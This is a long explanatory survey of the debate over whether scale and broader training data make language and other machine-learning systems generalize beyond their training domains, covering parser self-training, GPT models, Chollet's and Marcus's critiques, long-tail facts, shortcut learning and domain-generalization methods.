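*The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) argues from the history of AI that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective". Sutton wrote that researchers in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision first built their own understanding of the subject into their systems. This helped in the short term but later held back progress, until methods that used far more computation for search and learning overtook these systems. Sutton concluded that researchers should build systems that can make discoveries, rather than build in what people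 have already discovered, as Cyc did. But the program that beat the world chess champion in 1997 could only play chess. Sutton's examples are good evidence that general methods win within a domain, but weaker evidence that a single trained system will work in many domains.

### How breadth could favour patterns that carry over

Supporters of broad training also propose a mechanism by which a system could succeed on unfamiliar material. Consider a system that classifies reviews as favourable or unfavourable. In restaurant reviews, the word "cold" usually signals a complaint. Suppose that relying on this word gives the right answer for 95 percent of restaurant reviews, while relying on whether the reviewer would buy again gives the right answer 85 percent of the time for any product. A system that learns only from restaurant reviews and has room for only one clue does best with "cold".

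Now suppose the training data contain equal numbers of reviews of ten kinds of product, and that for nine of them "cold" predicts no better than chance. The average accuracy of "cold" falls to (95 + 9 × 50) / 10 = 54.5 percent, while the other clue still gives 85 percent. Training therefore favours the other clue, which holds for all ten kinds and probably works for an eleventh too. Accuracy on restaurant reviews drops by ten percentage points, which is the kind of loss that supporters of separate systems warn about.

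The argument pairs broader data with larger models because a larger model can avoid that loss. It has the capacity to use "cold" for restaurants and the other clue elsewhere, for an average of (95 + 9 × 85) / 10 = 86 percent. Daumé's copied features similarly separated shared and local knowledge, but they required labelled domains, whereas a large model may learn to recognise domains from the text.

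Training on ten domains does not stop a system from relying on a pattern that happens to hold in all ten but fails in an eleventh. If all ten collections contain carefully edited reviews, for example, the system can safely depend on correct spelling until it has to process reviews that people typed in a hurry.

### From newspaper text to fiction

Parsing is a harder case than choosing between "then" and "than", because ordinary text does not come with grammatical trees. Banko and Brill estimated that people would need 1.5 million hours just to check the part-of-speech labels in a billion words. McClosky and colleagues therefore tried to improve a Journal-trained parser's performance on the Brown corpus without using any annotated Brown text. Their baseline was Charniak's parser, which had F-scores of 89.7 on the Journal and 82.9 on Brown.

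One of their two techniques was reranking. A parser builds its analysis from small pieces and has trouble accounting for how distant parts of a sentence fit together. In reranking, the parser returns its 50 most probable analyses of each sentence, and a second program compares them as wholes. This program uses more than a million features, such as whether two phrases joined by "and" have similar structures, and learns how much weight to give each one from Journal sentences with known analyses. The list usually contains a better analysis than the parser's first choice. In one comparison, picking the best of the 50 every time would have raised the F-score from 82.6 to 91.9. The reranker raised the score on the Brown test from 82.9 to 85.2.

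The other technique was self-training, in which a parser learns from its own output. The Journal-trained parser and reranker analysed up to 2.5 million unannotated sentences from the Los Angeles Times. McClosky and colleagues added the top-ranked analyses to the Journal treebank, treating them like human annotations, and retrained the parser. The new parser scored 87.8 on Brown with reranking. Together, the two techniques cut the error by more than a quarter, from 17.1 to 12.2.

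The table gives F-scores on the Brown test for each combination of parser and reranker.

| Training text for the parser | Parser alone | With Journal reranker | With Brown reranker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Journal | 82.9 | 85.2 | 85.2 |
| Journal and self-parsed Los Angeles Times | 87.1 | 87.8 | 87.9 |
| Brown | 86.7 | 88.2 | 88.4 |

A system trained entirely on the Brown corpus scored 88.4, only 0.6 points more than the one trained on news. Without a reranker, the self-trained news parser scored slightly higher than the Brown parser, though the Brown parser learned from a smaller treebank. A reranker trained on Brown was not significantly better than one trained on the Wall Street Journal, so the corrections learned from the Journal must have been mostly about English in general.

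A parser can improve by training on its own answers, mistakes included, but this kind of training can also reduce accuracy. When Banko and Brill added machine-labelled text to their training data, accuracy at choosing between "then" and "than" rose from 96.2 percent to 97.2 percent, then fell to 95.9 percent as they added more. McClosky and colleagues' parser had the advantage of learning from analyses better than its own, because the reranker had already corrected many of its choices.

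They suggest that the added text also filled gaps in the Journal's statistics. A verb that never occurs in the Journal treebank might occur hundreds of times in the Los Angeles Times, often in sentences simple enough for the parser to analyse correctly. The parser can learn from these sentences whether the verb usually takes an object, and apply that when parsing a novel. If this is right, news could help with fiction because much of what the parser lacked was ordinary English that a financial newspaper seldom uses. Gildea had found that Journal text added little to a parser already trained on Brown, but the Journal could not supply words and constructions it did not contain.

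More news text brought diminishing returns. On a separate portion of Brown, the first 250,000 sentences raised the F-score with reranking from 85.8 to 87.2, and the next 2.25 million raised it only to 87.7. The Brown-trained system still did better on general fiction, adventure, romance, mystery and letters. The news system did relatively better on sentences with many prepositions, which fits Sekine's counts for press reportage. On transcribed telephone conversations, which are much less like news text than Brown is, the two techniques raised the score only from 74.0 to 77.0.

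### Language models and tasks they were not trained for

Later parsers took their general knowledge of English from pre-trained language models, but a parser still does only one task. In 2019, Radford and colleagues at OpenAI extended the argument to new tasks in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, which introduced GPT-2. They trained it only to predict the next word in about eight million web pages. They reasoned that the web contains many examples of people doing tasks. A page may contain a French sentence followed by its English translation, or a long post followed by "TL;DR" ("too long; didn't read") and a summary. A model that predicts such pages well has to learn something about translating and summarising.

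GPT-2 answered questions about a passage without training on the 127,000 examples written for the task, and it did as well as three of the four systems Radford and colleagues compared it with. But its summaries scored barely higher than three sentences picked at random from the article.

GPT-3, which Brown and colleagues presented in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), was more than a hundred times larger than GPT-2. A user could type a few solved examples and a new question, and the model would continue the pattern without further training. Brown and colleagues tested eight models of different sizes and found that average accuracy over 42 benchmarks rose steadily with size. The largest model added two-digit numbers almost perfectly but got only about one in ten five-digit sums right.

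### Scores that rise together

Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on most others, which we would not expect if each skill depended on separate preparation. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto found in *Observational Scaling Laws* (2024) that three numbers per model accounted for about 97 percent of the variation in scores on a set of standard benchmarks. The most important of the three was a measure of general ability. In *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025), Greg Burnham of the research group Epoch AI found a similar general factor among newer models. He also found a smaller factor that distinguished models that were good at long tasks with software tools but weaker at mathematics and images, many of them Anthropic's Claude models.

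Models that improve in general also improve in specialist subjects, as in the medical tests by Warner and colleagues. Language models have also proved long-standing conjectures in mathematics.

The main objection is that a broad average score can hide narrow failures. If a model's accuracy on one of 42 benchmarks falls from 90 to 40 percent, the average falls by only 1.2 points, and modest gains elsewhere can cancel that out. GPT-3's average score rose with model size, but the largest model was still at chance on a test of whether a word has the same sense in two sentences. Correlations can also hide failures because they depend on differences between models. If every model fails on the same kind of hospital note, the failure has no effect on the correlation.

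Supporters of scale reply that an average benchmark score is informative because scores on different benchmarks are closely related. A model with a high average is therefore less likely to fail at any particular task, though it still could. Supporters can also point out that many narrow failures disappear in later models. For example, five-digit addition is no longer difficult for the best ones.

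The strength of this reply depends on why the scores rise together. A model that has learned patterns common to many tasks would improve on all of them at once, but so would a model whose developer had collected training material for each benchmark separately. The correlation between the scores could be just as high in the second case.

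## The case that larger training data hides narrow competence

Scores can also rise with scale because a larger corpus covers more of the material that people use for tests. A test that was out-of-domain for an older system may be in-domain for a newer one, which then scores higher even if it is no better with material unlike its training data. Gildea could test a parser on unfamiliar text by training it on the Wall Street Journal and testing it on the Brown corpus. A mystery story from that corpus is familiar material for a language model trained on thousands of novels, so a high score on it is an in-domain result.

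### An invented example

Suppose researchers could sort test items into those close to a system's training data and those far from it. System A gets 94 percent of the close items right and 14 percent of the distant ones, while system B gets 90 percent of both. The table shows their total scores on tests with different mixes of close and distant items. All the figures are invented.

| Share of close items | System A | System B |
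|---|---|---|
| 50% | 54% | 90% |
| 80% | 78% | 90% |
| 95% | 90% | 90% |
| 99% | 93.2% | 90% |

If 95 percent of the test items are close, a buyer who sees only the total scores cannot tell systems A and B apart. If half are distant, A gets barely more than half the test right, while B does as well as before.

The rows can also represent stages in the growth of A's corpus. If A's developer adds training text until the share of close items in a fixed test rises from 50 to 95 percent, A's score rises from 54 to 90 percent, although its accuracy on each kind of item stays the same. Better generalization would instead raise A's 14 percent accuracy on distant items. Supporters and critics of scale disagree about whether more data and larger models raise accuracy on distant items or mainly turn distant items into close ones.

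Supporters can reply that broad coverage does work wherever real inputs resemble the training data. On a test with 99 percent close items, A is the better system, and people whose questions are all close have no reason to prefer B. But distant items cause a disproportionate share of A's errors. When they make up 5 percent of the test, they cause 43 percent of its errors, and they may all come from the same users, such as the staff of a hospital that keeps records in an unusual way.

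### Buying skill with data

The best-known version of this argument is in François Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). Chollet argues that developers can get a system to almost any level of skill at a task with enough training data or built-in knowledge, and that this skill is then little evidence of how well the system generalizes.

Chollet gives the example of a lookup table that stores situations from a video game, each with the right action, and responds to a new situation with the action for the most similar stored one. Given unlimited examples, it could play any video game well. It even generalizes a little, since it can handle situations slightly different from the stored ones. But how different they can be depends on its rule for measuring similarity, which more examples do not improve.

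Chollet thought the neural networks of 2019 resembled lookup tables. OpenAI Five learned the video game Dota 2 from 45,000 years of play and beat top human players in a restricted version of the game, with 16 characters instead of more than 100. Within days of its public release, players who were not champions had found strategies that reliably beat it.

Chollet proposed defining intelligence as the efficiency with which a system turns its prior knowledge and experience into new skills. By this definition, a system that needs a thousand times as many examples as another to reach the same score is equally skilled but less intelligent. He also distinguished degrees of generalization. Local generalization means handling new cases of a known task, such as new photographs of cats and dogs. Broad generalization covers a whole field of activity, including situations the developers did not foresee,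 such as making coffee in a stranger's kitchen. Extreme generalization extends to entirely new kinds of task.

On this account, a task tests broad generalization only if it is new to the developers as well as the system, because developers who know a test can prepare the system for it. Adding tasks to a benchmark doesn't make it a test of broad generalization if the developers know them all in advance.

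Chollet conceded that adding data is "a fair strategy" for anyone who only wants skill at a particular task. He also allowed that neural networks might later show stronger generalization, though he thought high skill alone could not demonstrate it. His test, ARC, consists of abstract visual puzzles that people find easy and that he designed to resist memorization. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) accepts that Chollet's definition is hard to satisfy by adding training data, but objects that the test may measure aptitude for one class of puzzle instead of general intelligence. In that case, a developer could gain skill at the puzzles too, by generating many similar ones for training.

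Chollet emphasizes that people also do worse on unfamiliar problems. People can find a nearly shortest route through a small set of points by eye, but when asked for the longest route, they do worse than one of the simplest mechanical rules. They can fit shapes together in two dimensions, but they struggle in three and effectively can't do it in four. Chollet concludes that no intelligence is general in an absolute sense and that researchers should compare how efficiently people and machines learn within the range of human tasks. Since people also fail at some tasks, a fair critic of scale has to argue that a system's accuracy falls much faster than a person's as tasks become less familiar.

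### Language models as approximate retrievers

Subbarao Kambhampati, who studies automated planning at Arizona State University, applies a similar argument to language models in *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?* (2024), describing what they do as "universal approximate retrieval". Unlike a database, which returns stored records exactly, a language model reconstructs a probable answer word by word, so its wording can be new even when it has not worked anything out. Kambhampati compares this to asking job candidates why manhole covers are round. The question may once have revealed how a candidate reasons, but a good answer now mostly shows that the candidate has studied lists of interview questions, and a model trained on the web has had access to most of those lists.

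Kambhampati's group gave models block-stacking problems, then disguised the names of the objects and actions to separate retrieval from planning. The disguised problems had the same logic but looked unlike anything in the training data. GPT-4 solved about 30 percent of the ordinary problems, and its accuracy collapsed on the disguised ones. Conventional planning programs, which search for a sequence of actions by following explicit rules, solved both kinds easily.

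Reasoning models, which write a long intermediate text before they answer, did much better. *(How) Do Reasoning Models Reason?* (Kambhampati, Stechly and Valmeekam, 2025) reports that OpenAI's o1-preview solved 97.8 percent of the ordinary block problems and 52.8 percent of the disguised ones. Every ordinary language model tested on the disguised problems solved less than 1 percent of them.

Kambhampati and colleagues explain the gain in reasoning models without giving up the view that language models work by retrieval. To train a reasoning model, developers have it generate many attempts at a problem whose answer a program can check, then adjust the model to make the successful attempts more likely. After many rounds, the model can produce at once what previously took repeated guessing and checking. The researchers call this "compiling reasoning into retrieval". They wrote that "the jury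 is still out" on whether reasoning models had moved beyond retrieval.

Results from newer models have weakened the evidence from disguised names. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) created 360 new tasks in eight planning domains, including block-stacking tasks with up to 477 blocks. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 of them, and the best conventional planner solved 234. When Corrêa and colleagues replaced every name with a random string, Gemini still solved 231, while GPT-5 dropped further, from 205 to 152.

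Gemini's intermediate text showed that it often recognised four of the domains from their structure alone, such as the puzzle Sokoban from a grid with boxes to push. Memory may have helped it in those domains. It never identified the other four, yet the number of tasks it solved in them fell only from 141 to 134. This is hard to explain if the model depended on recalling a familiar domain by name. But all eight domains come from a public 2023 competition, so their structure may have been in the training data even though the tasks were new.

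Kambhampati has since changed his position slightly. In Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026), he still describes reasoning models as approximate retrievers, but places them "somewhere in the middle" between pattern matching and reasoning, closer to pattern matching. He compares the intermediate text they produce to words that people mumble to jog their memory. His group had found that replacing correct intermediate text with incorrect or irrelevant text did not reduce performance on a formal task. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI disagreed, telling Quanta that the company's model was "reasoning like a human would".

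Retrieval and generalization differ in degree if a system can be somewhere in the middle. Chollet's lookup table already generalizes a little, and a system that retrieves small pieces and combines them in new ways generalizes much more. Recent mathematics shows how much can be done by combining pieces this way. A few days before Gowers wrote *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?* (2026), OpenAI announced solutions to ten major problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science. Nobody had written these solutions before, so no model could have retrieved them whole. Kambhampati himself, asked about an earlier OpenAI proof, said "We are in wondrous times." But Gowers does not think the models are better than people at every aspect of mathematics, because if they were, they would be producing a flood of results, given how fast they work. The models have clearly gone beyond reproducing known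 answers, but it remains uncertain how far from familiar methods they can work.

### Marcus on extrapolation

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, has argued since 1998 that neural networks generalize within the range of their training data and tend to fail outside it. He told Communications of the ACM that "approximating a function is not the same thing as learning a function."

There are about 8 billion pairs of five-digit numbers to multiply, and adding a digit to both numbers makes the number of pairs a hundred times larger, so a corpus can contain only a tiny sample of the longer problems. A system that estimates answers from similar examples will make mistakes on them. A calculator follows a rule that works for all of them, and Marcus says in *This one important fact about current AI explains almost everything* that this is why people still use calculators for arithmetic.

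Marcus finds the same division in human language. In the 1990s, he and the psychologist Steven Pinker argued that people form irregular past tenses, such as "sang", by similarity to other verbs, and regular ones by a rule that adds *-ed*. The rule applies even to a verb unlike any the speaker has heard, as in Pinker's example "Yeltsin outgorbacheved Gorbachev". Marcus wants AI systems to combine both methods too, using neural networks to recognise patterns and explicit rules to reason.

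In *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI*, Marcus describes a 2026 experiment at Tufts University with a hybrid system of this kind. It solved 95 percent of three-block versions of a classic puzzle, while the best purely neural system solved 34 percent. It also solved 78 percent of four-block versions, which it had not seen before, while the neural systems solved none. Marcus acknowledges that the hybrid was purpose-built. Chollet's objection that a system can gain skill from more data without becoming more general also applies to built-in knowledge, so this result is only weak evidence that hybrids are more general.

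The most direct reply to Marcus is that later models fixed most of the flaws he had listed in earlier ones, as Astral Codex Ten's *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling* points out. Marcus granted that later models were more likely to answer any given example correctly, but he saw no reason to think the underlying problem had changed. The improvement is consistent with the invented example, since system A would do better on a published list of hard questions once its corpus included similar ones. It would also be consistent with real progress on distant items. Unless a critic specifies in advance which new successes would count against the view, no later success can refute it.

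In *A Knockout Blow for LLMs?*, Marcus also accepts that people fail at some of the same puzzles. But he argues that people usually fail for lack of memory, which is no excuse for a computer, and that a machine should combine human adaptability with a computer's reliability. That is a reasonable demand for a product, but it is a different standard from asking a machine to generalize as well as a person.

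Marcus still holds to his argument about extrapolation, but his comments on mathematics in late 2026 are more open than his earlier ones. In *Brief remark on OpenAI's giant math drop*, Marcus (2026) wrote that the system behind a set of OpenAI results might be "a legitimate step toward AGI" (artificial general intelligence), or might have no generality outside fields where a program can check the answers. In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with help of Claude!*, published in November, Marcus (2026) called the proof "truly, genuinely amazing" but stressed that a talented mathematician had guided the model for months.

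### Rare facts and rare cases

Broader training data solves the problem only if the corpus resembles the world, and critics argue that much of the world consists of rare cases. A thousand diseases that each affect one patient in 10,000 could together account for a tenth of all patients. A corpus may cover common diseases well but contain almost nothing about most of these rare ones.

Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, compared models' accuracy on simple factual questions with the number of relevant documents in their training data, using models whose training data were public. For a question such as where the poet Dante was born, they counted the documents that mentioned both Dante and Florence. BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters (numbers adjusted during training), answered about 25 percent of trivia questions correctly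 when there were around 10 relevant documents, and more than 55 percent when there were around 10,000.

To check whether questions about rare facts are simply harder, Kandpal and colleagues looked at answers from people who had the relevant text in front of them. These people did best on the rare facts. The researchers also trained a smaller model twice, once on a full corpus and once without the documents relevant to a sample of questions. The second model did much worse on questions that originally had many relevant documents, so the documents themselves were making the difference.

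Neither larger models nor broader data seemed likely to be an easy remedy. Kandpal and colleagues extended the trend across BLOOM models of different sizes and estimated that a model would need more than 10¹⁸ parameters, over five million times as many as the largest BLOOM, to match people on questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents. Such a long extrapolation from 2022 models is a poor forecast for later ones, which differ in training as well as size. Their finding that five corpora from different sources covered much the same facts may hold up better. Document counts correlated at 0.87 to 0.97 between the corpora, so adding one to another would mostly add more about facts that were already common. Wu (2026), in *Data Optimization for LLMs*, still lists this imbalance among the main defects of training data, noting that web text greatly under-represents technical material and less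 widely used languages.

When Kandpal and colleagues gave models the Wikipedia passage containing the answer, accuracy rose most on rare facts. With the passage, the models did better on rare facts than on common ones, as people did. They could use information about unfamiliar subjects once they had it, so this result counts against the idea that they were competent only with familiar material.

The experiment tested memory for facts that a model cannot infer, such as where an obscure poet was born. A general rule may, however, cover a rare situation. Marcus cites a crash involving a driverless car and an overturned double trailer. According to Philip Koopman, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, the car's system had not been trained on pictures of an overturned double trailer and could not identify it. A person would have seen that something big was in the road, and a rule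 against driving into big things would have been enough to avoid the crash.

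## The case that systems learn patterns that hold only in their training data

A system trained on photographs of ordinary traffic might learn to avoid the shapes of cars and upright trucks rather than to avoid anything big, since both rules work equally well on those photographs. Some researchers think this is the main cause of out-of-domain failure, and that which pattern a system learns matters more than how much data it learns from.

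### Two rules that fit the same examples

In this invented example, a shop trains a program on four messages to pick out complaints from its mail. Rule A treats a message as a complaint if it reports a fault, and Rule B does so if the message contains the word "not".

| Message | Use | Right answer | Rule A | Rule B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The kettle does not heat up | Training | Complaint | Complaint | Complaint |
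| The lid will not close | Training | Complaint | Complaint | Complaint |
| It arrived on Tuesday | Training | Other | Other | Other |
| My sister has the same one | Training | Other | Other | Other |
| The handle broke off | New | Complaint | Complaint | Other |
| I could not be happier | New | Other | Other | Complaint |

Both rules classify every training message correctly, but rule B gets both new messages wrong, while rule A still gets them right. Adding a thousand training messages like the first four would leave the rules tied, but adding just one like "The handle broke off" would count against rule B.

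Real corpora usually contain a few such exceptions. If the rules disagree on one message in 200, and rule A is always right, a program that uses rule B scores 99.5 percent on an in-domain test. Collecting a hundred times as much mail from the same customers would not change that score. The larger corpus would contain a hundred times as many exceptions, and a large model might learn from them, but it would gain only half a percentage point. Mail from another shop would help more if its customers used "not" differently.

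### Shortcuts

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, call rules like B shortcuts. A shortcut does well on standard benchmarks but fails under more demanding conditions. To demonstrate this, they trained a small neural network to tell pictures of stars and moons apart. In the training pictures, stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The moons were also smaller. The network could have used shape, as people would, or size or position. It used position, and its accuracy fell to chance when the shapes appeared elsewhere.

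A program that detected pneumonia in X-rays did well at several hospitals and surprisingly badly at new ones. It had learned to recognise which hospital a scan came from, for instance by a metal marker in the image, and this helped it predict pneumonia because the disease was more common at some hospitals than at others.

Geirhos and colleagues argue that standard training favours simple rules and does little to make a network use more evidence once one clue is enough. They also argue that more data rarely removes shortcuts, because large collections contain the same regularities as small ones. For example, most photographs of cows show grass, however many one collects. They support this claim with a survey of examples, not an experiment that varied the amount of data.

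Animals also learn shortcuts. Geirhos and colleagues describe rats that seemed to navigate a maze by colour but were smelling the paint. They also concede that the "intended" rule depends on what people expect, so a rule is a shortcut only relative to some purpose.

### Three tests of language systems

*Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems* (Jia and Liang, 2017) tested whether systems that answer questions about Wikipedia paragraphs rely on shortcuts. Other researchers had argued that a system could answer many of the questions by matching keywords and returning a phrase of the right type, such as a name or a date. Jia and Liang therefore added to each paragraph a sentence that shared words with the question but did not answer it. Asked which quarterback was 38 in Super Bowl XXXIII, a leading system correctly answered John Elway. After they added "Quarterback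 Jeff Dean had jersey number 37 in Champ Bowl XXXIV", it answered Jeff Dean.

"Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems" tested 16 systems by adding a sentence to each passage that resembled the question but did not change the correct answer. Each question had up to five such sentences, and the test used whichever one lowered the system's score most. The systems' average F-score, which measures word overlap with the correct answers, fell from 75.4 to 36.4. People's scores fell from 92.6 to 79.5, but some of that drop reflects ordinary slips, because the test counted the worst of several attempts. With one added sentence chosen at random, people lost 3.4 points and the systems lost about 29.

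The second test concerned natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. To build the SNLI corpus, researchers showed people a photo caption and asked them to write one sentence of each kind. MultiNLI used the same procedure with text from many genres. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple classifier that saw only the second sentence of each pair. The correct answer depends on both sentences, so the classifier should have done no better than guessing, or about 35 percent. It got 67.0 percent right on SNLI and about 53 percent on MultiNLI.

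The classifier had learned the writers' habits. Writers often made a contradiction by adding "nobody" or "never", or by saying that someone was sleeping. They replaced "dog" with "animal" when the sentence had to be true. They added a purpose when it might be true, such as "to catch a stick", a phrase that also appeared in the example they were given.

MultiNLI has two test sets, one from the same genres as its training data and one from different genres. The classifier scored 53.9 percent on the first and 52.3 percent on the second, so the shortcut worked almost as well out of domain. A test on new genres can therefore miss a shortcut if people wrote all the questions in the same way.

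Gururangan and colleagues then divided the test items into easy ones, which their classifier had got right, and hard ones, which it had got wrong. The best of three full inference systems scored 93.4 percent on the easy SNLI items and 72.7 percent on the hard ones. It must have learned something beyond these cues to get so many hard items right, but its overall score of 86.5 percent overstated its ability to draw inferences. Deleting the easy items from the training data would not safely fix the problem. If researchers removed every contradiction containing "no", the word would appear mostly in the other two classes and become a new shortcut. Systems can also learn real inferences from some easy items, such as that a dog is an animal.

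The third test, HANS, comes from McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*. It targets three rules that a system might use to decide that a second sentence follows from the first:

| Rule: the second sentence follows if it | First sentence | Second sentence, which does not follow |
|---|---|---|
| uses only words from the first | The judge was thanked by the lawyer | The judge thanked the lawyer |
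| is an unbroken string of words from the first | The judge near the lawyer smiled | The lawyer smiled |
| is a complete grammatical unit of the first | If the lawyer slept, the judge left | The lawyer slept |

These rules usually work on ordinary inference data. Gururangan and colleagues found that in SNLI, 8.8 percent of the second sentences that follow logically from the first use only words from the first, compared with 0.2 percent of the other second sentences. If the three classes are equally common, the word rule is right about 96 percent of the time when it applies. But McCoy and colleagues found that systems trained on MultiNLI did very poorly on HANS. These systems included BERT, a pre-trained language model that was then among the best.

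### Underspecification

A poor result on HANS could mean that the training data make the shortcut unavoidable, or that the data fit several rules and training happened to produce a model that uses a bad one. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call the second situation underspecification. A training procedure is underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on in-domain tests but behave differently elsewhere.

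A program that looks for skin cancer in photographs can learn to rely on ink marks. Doctors had drawn these marks around the spots that worried them, so the marks carried information that might be missing from the rest of the picture, and the most accurate program on such photographs had to use them. Every well-trained copy would then share the fault, whereas in an underspecified case, copies trained in the same way should differ.

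D'Amour and colleagues checked this by training BERT five times from different random starting points and then fine-tuning each version 20 times on MultiNLI. The 100 models scored between 83.4 and 84.4 percent on the standard in-domain test, but their scores varied far more on HANS and other tests designed to expose shortcuts. A model's rank on the standard test had almost no correlation with its rank on HANS (0.07), and doing well on one shortcut test usually did little to predict results on the others. HANS results therefore describe particular trained models, and a developer who picks the model with the best in-domain score is choosing almost at random with respect to HANS performance.

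The same problem affects systems that search data for ways to predict outcomes. D'Amour and colleagues trained 15 models to predict kidney injury from hospital records. The models had similar in-domain scores, but the training procedure did not determine how much they would rely on the time of day and the number of tests ordered. Both reflect hospital routine as well as the patient's health, and routines differ between hospitals.

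Underspecification is encouraging in one way, because it means a better rule need not be less accurate in-domain. But developers have to test for the behaviour they want, since ordinary scores do not measure it.

### Shortcuts in later models

Pre-training on more text did not end the problem. Geirhos and colleagues report that BERT learned to choose between arguments partly based on the presence of the word "not", and that its accuracy fell to chance when researchers removed such cues. D'Amour and colleagues tested five copies of BERT, identical except for their random starting points, for reliance on social stereotypes. The copies' scores spanned 3.35 points, a wider range than that of the top six models on the test's public leaderboard, even though those models differed in size, design and training data.

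A newer model, Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, can still lose accuracy when only irrelevant details change. In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) added distracting text to multiple-choice questions, and the model's accuracy fell from 65 to 55 percent. Rewording lowered its accuracy from 98 to 71 percent on a task that involved working out which of two people a sentence referred to. The researchers chose these changes because they caused errors, so the figures do not measure how often such failures occur. Finding out whether larger models use fewer shortcuts would require the same tests on models of several sizes.

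Language models can also put shortcuts into new training data. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) repeated the experiment of hiding the first sentence, using sentence pairs written by language models. Classifiers again did much better than guessing. Classifiers trained on one model's sentences did much better on other models' sentences than on SNLI, which suggests that the models write in similar ways. A corpus drawn from several language models may therefore be less varied than it looks.

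### Built-in structure as a remedy

When the training data fit more than one rule, designers can narrow the choice by building some of what they know into the system. Geirhos and colleagues note that a common type of image network could not have used position to tell stars from moons, because its design makes it treat a shape the same way wherever it appears.

*Grammar-driven versus Data-driven* compares a Dutch parser built on hand-written rules with two that learn everything from a treebank. The first, Alpino, has more than 800 hand-written grammar rules, a large hand-made dictionary and a statistical component that chooses among the possible analyses. The other two are MST and Malt. All three learned their statistics from newspaper text, and Plank and van Noord tested them on 23 other domains, ten from Wikipedia and 13 from a collection that included science, politics and finance. The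 table shows the percentage of words that each parser linked correctly in newspaper text, then the average change in percentage points in the other domains, weighted by domain size.

| Parser | Newspaper | Change on Wikipedia | Change on the other collection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpino | 90.76 | +0.81 | +0.22 |
| MST | 83.63 | −2.2 | −0.27 |
| Malt | 79.95 | +0.59 | +0.40 |

Alpino was the most accurate parser in every domain, and its accuracy varied significantly less across domains than MST's. But it did not vary significantly less than that of Malt, which has no hand-written grammar, so a parser does not need such a grammar to stay steady across domains. The comparison may also favour Alpino slightly, because annotators made the test treebanks by correcting its output.

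A follow-up experiment pointed to the parsers' use of particular words as a source of their losses in new domains. Plank and van Noord, in *Dutch Dependency Parser Performance Across Domains*, retrained the parsers without any features that mentioned words. MST's average loss on Wikipedia shrank from 2.2 points to 0.44, but its accuracy on newspaper text fell by more than ten points. Word statistics thus made MST less steady across domains but much more accurate. Alpino lost only 1.4 points on newspaper text because it still had its dictionary and grammar.

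Structure has a different effect in machine translation. Older statistical translators join stored translations of phrases and have a mechanism that makes them account for the whole source sentence. A neural translator works more like a language model guided by the source sentence, and nothing forces it to use all of that sentence. Koehn and Knowles (2017), in *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation*, found that neural translators did worse than statistical ones on out-of-domain text in almost all cases.

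Two years later, the out-of-domain scores of neural and statistical translation systems had evened out. In *Domain Robustness in Neural Machine Translation*, Müller, Rios and Sennrich (2019) trained both kinds of system on German medical text with English translations and tested them on software manuals, the Koran, laws and film subtitles. They scored the output with BLEU, which measures its overlap with a human translation on a scale from 0 to 100. On medical text, the neural system scored 61.5 and the statistical one 58.4. On the other four domains, the neural system averaged 11.7 and the statistical one 11.8.

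The two systems had similar averages but made different mistakes. The neural system translated a German subtitle meaning "But be subtle about it" as "Pharmacokinetic parameters are not significantly affected in patients with renal impairment". Müller judged a sample of 100 sentences per domain without knowing which system had produced them. Out-of-domain, 35 percent of the neural translations were at least partly fluent but did not convey the meaning, compared with 4 percent of the statistical ones. The statistical system was often clumsy. Overall, 57 percent of its translations failed to convey the meaning, compared with 84 percent for the neural system. These are one person's judgements, but the difference is large. The statistical system's structure made more of its failures easy for a reader to notice, though it did not make the system reliable.

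Broader training data helped far more. When Müller and colleagues trained the neural system on all five domains, its average score on the four previously unfamiliar domains rose from 11.7 to 35.4.

### Changed training objectives as a remedy

Another option is to change the training objective. Müller and colleagues also trained their neural translator to recreate the German sentence from its English translation, which is impossible if the translation does not depend on the German. This cut the share of fluent but wrong translations from 35 to 29 percent.

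More general methods compare several training domains and try to keep only the patterns that hold in all of them. Ordinary training minimises the average error over all examples, whereas one of these methods gives extra weight to the domain where the error is highest. Another, invariant risk minimization, looks for features from which the same final rule works best in every domain. If the shop's program were also trained on mail from customers who used "not" differently, such a method should steer it away from rule B.

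Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, compared eight of these methods with ordinary training on seven collections of images. They trained 45,900 networks, each time leaving out one domain, such as cartoons, and testing on it. Ordinary training averaged 67.0 percent accuracy, and the special methods ranged from 65.5 to 67.2. They tried three procedures for choosing each method's settings, and under all three, no method beat ordinary training by more than one point on average. Earlier papers had reported larger gains, but Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz used a larger network, more varied versions of the training images and careful tuning, and their ordinary training beat the published results of the special methods.

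One of the seven collections is a set of coloured digits. In two of its domains a digit's colour usually points to the right answer, and in the third it usually points to the wrong one. When Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz chose the settings with help from the test domain, invariant risk minimization scored 70.2 percent and ordinary training scored 58.5. When they used only the training domains, invariant risk minimization scored 51.8 percent and ordinary training scored 52.0. The method could find a better rule, but the researchers could not tell from the training domains which settings would find it.

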